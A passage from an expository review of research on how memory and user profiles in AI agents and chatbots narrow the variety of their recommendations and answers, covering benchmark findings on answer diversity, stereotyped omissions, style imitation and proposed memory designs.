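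Matz and colleagues conclude that personalized agents make people more distinctive but narrow their choices, while generic agents do the reverse. The first two rows support this, although the personalized agent narrowed choices only modestly, and only in content, measured by the embedding distance between item descriptions.

The lower half of the table complicates the conclusion. When agents picked one item at a time, the generic agent lost more diversity across categories than the agent with a chat summary. An agent can balance a list when it writes the whole list at once, but it may keep returning to the same category when it looks for the single best item each time. The largest losses came from the agent that treated each of its own picks as further evidence of the person's taste. An agent that shops for someone over several months might well work this way.

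Their measure of distinctiveness has the same weakness as distance from the average, because it captures how unpopular the items are, not how much users' lists differ. Personalization probably increased diversity between users here, since the agents had different summaries, but confirming this would require comparing the lists with one another.

Some people want a narrow list, so a loss of breadth on average needn't be a failure. A good agent would match the variety of each person's list to the variety of their own choices. Most of the personalized agents didn't do this, and people who made more varied choices were generally no more likely to get varied choices from their agents. The main exception was the agent that was given their past picks and chose the whole list at once.

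### Memory and repeated answers

Chatbots that remember earlier conversations raise the same problem for ordinary requests. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 preferences from real conversations and, for each, wrote a related request set in a different situation. For instance, someone who preferred Python for one kind of cloud program might need a language for something else. Python would be reasonable, but so would several other languages.

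Researchers collected ten answers to each request from six models, with and without memory, using five memory systems. They then grouped the answers that would be equally useful to the user. On average, memory lowered the entropy of the answers by 34 percent. All ten answers were equivalent for about 34 percent of requests with memory, compared with 6 percent without. GPT-6 Sol gave an average of 3.67 different answers without memory and 2.16 with the mem0 system.

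Tan and colleagues kept only requests that had produced varied answers in a pilot and for which the remembered preference was a natural answer, so memory had plenty of room to narrow the answers. The average loss across everything people ask would probably be smaller than these figures suggest. The study also had only one user per request, so it measured how varied each user's answers were, but not whether different users' answers moved apart.

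The same study also contains the best evidence against its main result. When the models received the full text of the earlier conversations instead of extracted memories, entropy didn't fall on average. It rose for three models and fell for the other three, with the largest drop for Claude Haiku 4.5. A memory system reduces a long history to a few statements about the user, which may make one preference look more important than it was. Adding 100 unrelated conversations to the history also reduced the loss of answer diversity, from 1.39 to 0.54 for one system and from 1.24 to 0.93 for mem0.

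A model can keep its variety by ignoring the remembered preference, but that isn't successful personalization. More frequent use of the preference tended to come with larger losses of variety, so it may be hard to use the preference without losing variety.

Users could do little about the narrowing. Asking for diverse answers had almost no effect, and raising the temperature above 1 added little variety. Rewording the request increased variety both with and without memory, so the gap between the two remained.

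Memory can also make answers to different questions more alike. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) asked models varied questions about each user's interests and measured the average embedding distance between the answers. For GPT-4o-mini, the distance fell from 0.72 without memory to 0.54–0.63 with memory. The models gave remembered facts more than twice as much attention as the user's question, even after adjusting for length, and the memory systems often retrieved facts unrelated to the question.

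A profile can narrow advice even when each answer contains several options. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the term preference narrowing, combined 50 user profiles with 100 requests for advice. They pooled the options that models gave across all the profiles, about 20 per request, and identified which would be useful to each user. On average, the 13 models mentioned 81 percent of a user's useful options without a profile and 43 percent with one. For GPT-5.4, the share fell from 87 to 34 percent.

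This score favours long lists, but a user may prefer three well-chosen options to fifteen. The size of the drop is also uncertain. A separate statistical analysis in the same study puts the effect of a profile at only 0.055, which would be 5.5 percentage points on the same scale. Both results show a drop, but their sizes are hard to reconcile.

### When a profile stands for a group

A profile may contain less information about an individual than about the kind of person they seem to be. In that case, personalization could increase the differences between groups' outputs while making the outputs within each group more alike.

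Wang and colleagues found that the useful options that models left out varied with the user's gender, age and physical health, and they conclude that personalization amplifies social stereotypes. For each option, they calculated

exclusion gap = exclusion rate in the group − exclusion rate among everyone else

where the exclusion rate is the share of people for whom the option was useful but missing. They say that a large gap means the attribute caused the omission, but the formula can't establish that. Suppose strength training would be useful to 80 percent of older users and 40 percent of younger ones, and the model omits it half the time for both. The exclusion rates are 40 and 20 percent, so there is a gap of 20 points even though the model treats the two groups alike. Comparing omissions only among people who would find the option useful would be fairer. Changing a single attribute in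 an otherwise identical profile would be a better test of causation.

Writing samples contain more individual detail than a list of attributes, but models often miss it. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave six models five samples from each of about 400 ordinary writers, along with a summary of what to write. The models imitated people's styles more closely in emails and news articles than in blogs and forum posts, where their writing often became generic in tone. Giving the models more samples helped only a little.

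Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers ran them at temperature 0, which favours typical wording, so the results may understate what current models can do. Still, later work has found similar limits. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026), GPT-4o had genuine samples of a writer's work to imitate, but standard authorship tests didn't consistently attribute its text to that writer. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) adds that success depends on the model and that some writers are easier to imitate than others.

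Personalization can make outputs differ between users even when it fails to imitate each user's style. The posts generated in Sawant's test differed from blogger to blogger, but they matched the right blogger's real posts better than the wrong one's only 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. That may be enough for diversity between users, but it's a poor result for someone who wants to sound like themselves.

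Profiles cause other problems even when they're accurate. The profiles in Wang and colleagues' study included physical and mental health, and models sometimes brought up personal details in answers that didn't need them. On a scale where 100 means no needless references to the user, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 100 without a profile and 12 with one.

An assistant can also keep using a stored preference after the user has lost the interest behind it. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes a user who asked for resources on Indian classical music. The assistant found suitable ones but still tied its answer to the user's old interest in Pacific Island texts and rhythms. Such reminders could discourage someone trying to develop a new taste, particularly if the assistant takes each reply as further evidence of the old one.

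### Designs that might avoid the narrowing

Several recent systems try to use memories only where they apply. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorted memories by area of life before giving them to the model. Across seven models, this reduced the influence of memories from one area on answers about another by an average of 8.8 percent. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) had the model reason about whether a preference was relevant to the request, which fixed 80 percent of the bad cases observed in a large commercial assistant.

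Users can also influence what the system remembers. In *AdaMem* (Wang, 2026), user feedback gradually changes written rules about what to store. In simulated ten-week stories, this raised the accuracy of answers about past conversations from 80 to 84 percent and reduced stored memory by 9 percent. Wang and colleagues recommend letting people delete memories or opt out altogether.

Better control over memory could prevent irrelevant or outdated personalization, but it may not restore variety, because a model that always applies the right preference could still keep giving the same answer. When Wang and colleagues asked models to first consider whether they needed the profile and memories, needless references dropped sharply, but GPT-5.4-mini's share of useful options rose only from 39 to 45 percent, compared with 87 percent without any personal information. Hu and colleagues found that filtering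 and compressing memories partly helped but often made the personalization worse.

A more direct approach is to let people choose how far an agent departs from their usual tastes. Matz and colleagues suggest an "exploration dial" for this but haven't tested one. The dial might need separate settings for how unusual and how varied the choices are, because their agents' choices often became more unusual but less varied, or the reverse.

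For now, someone who wants new ideas can turn memory off for that request, but the answers then come from the same probabilities as everyone else's.
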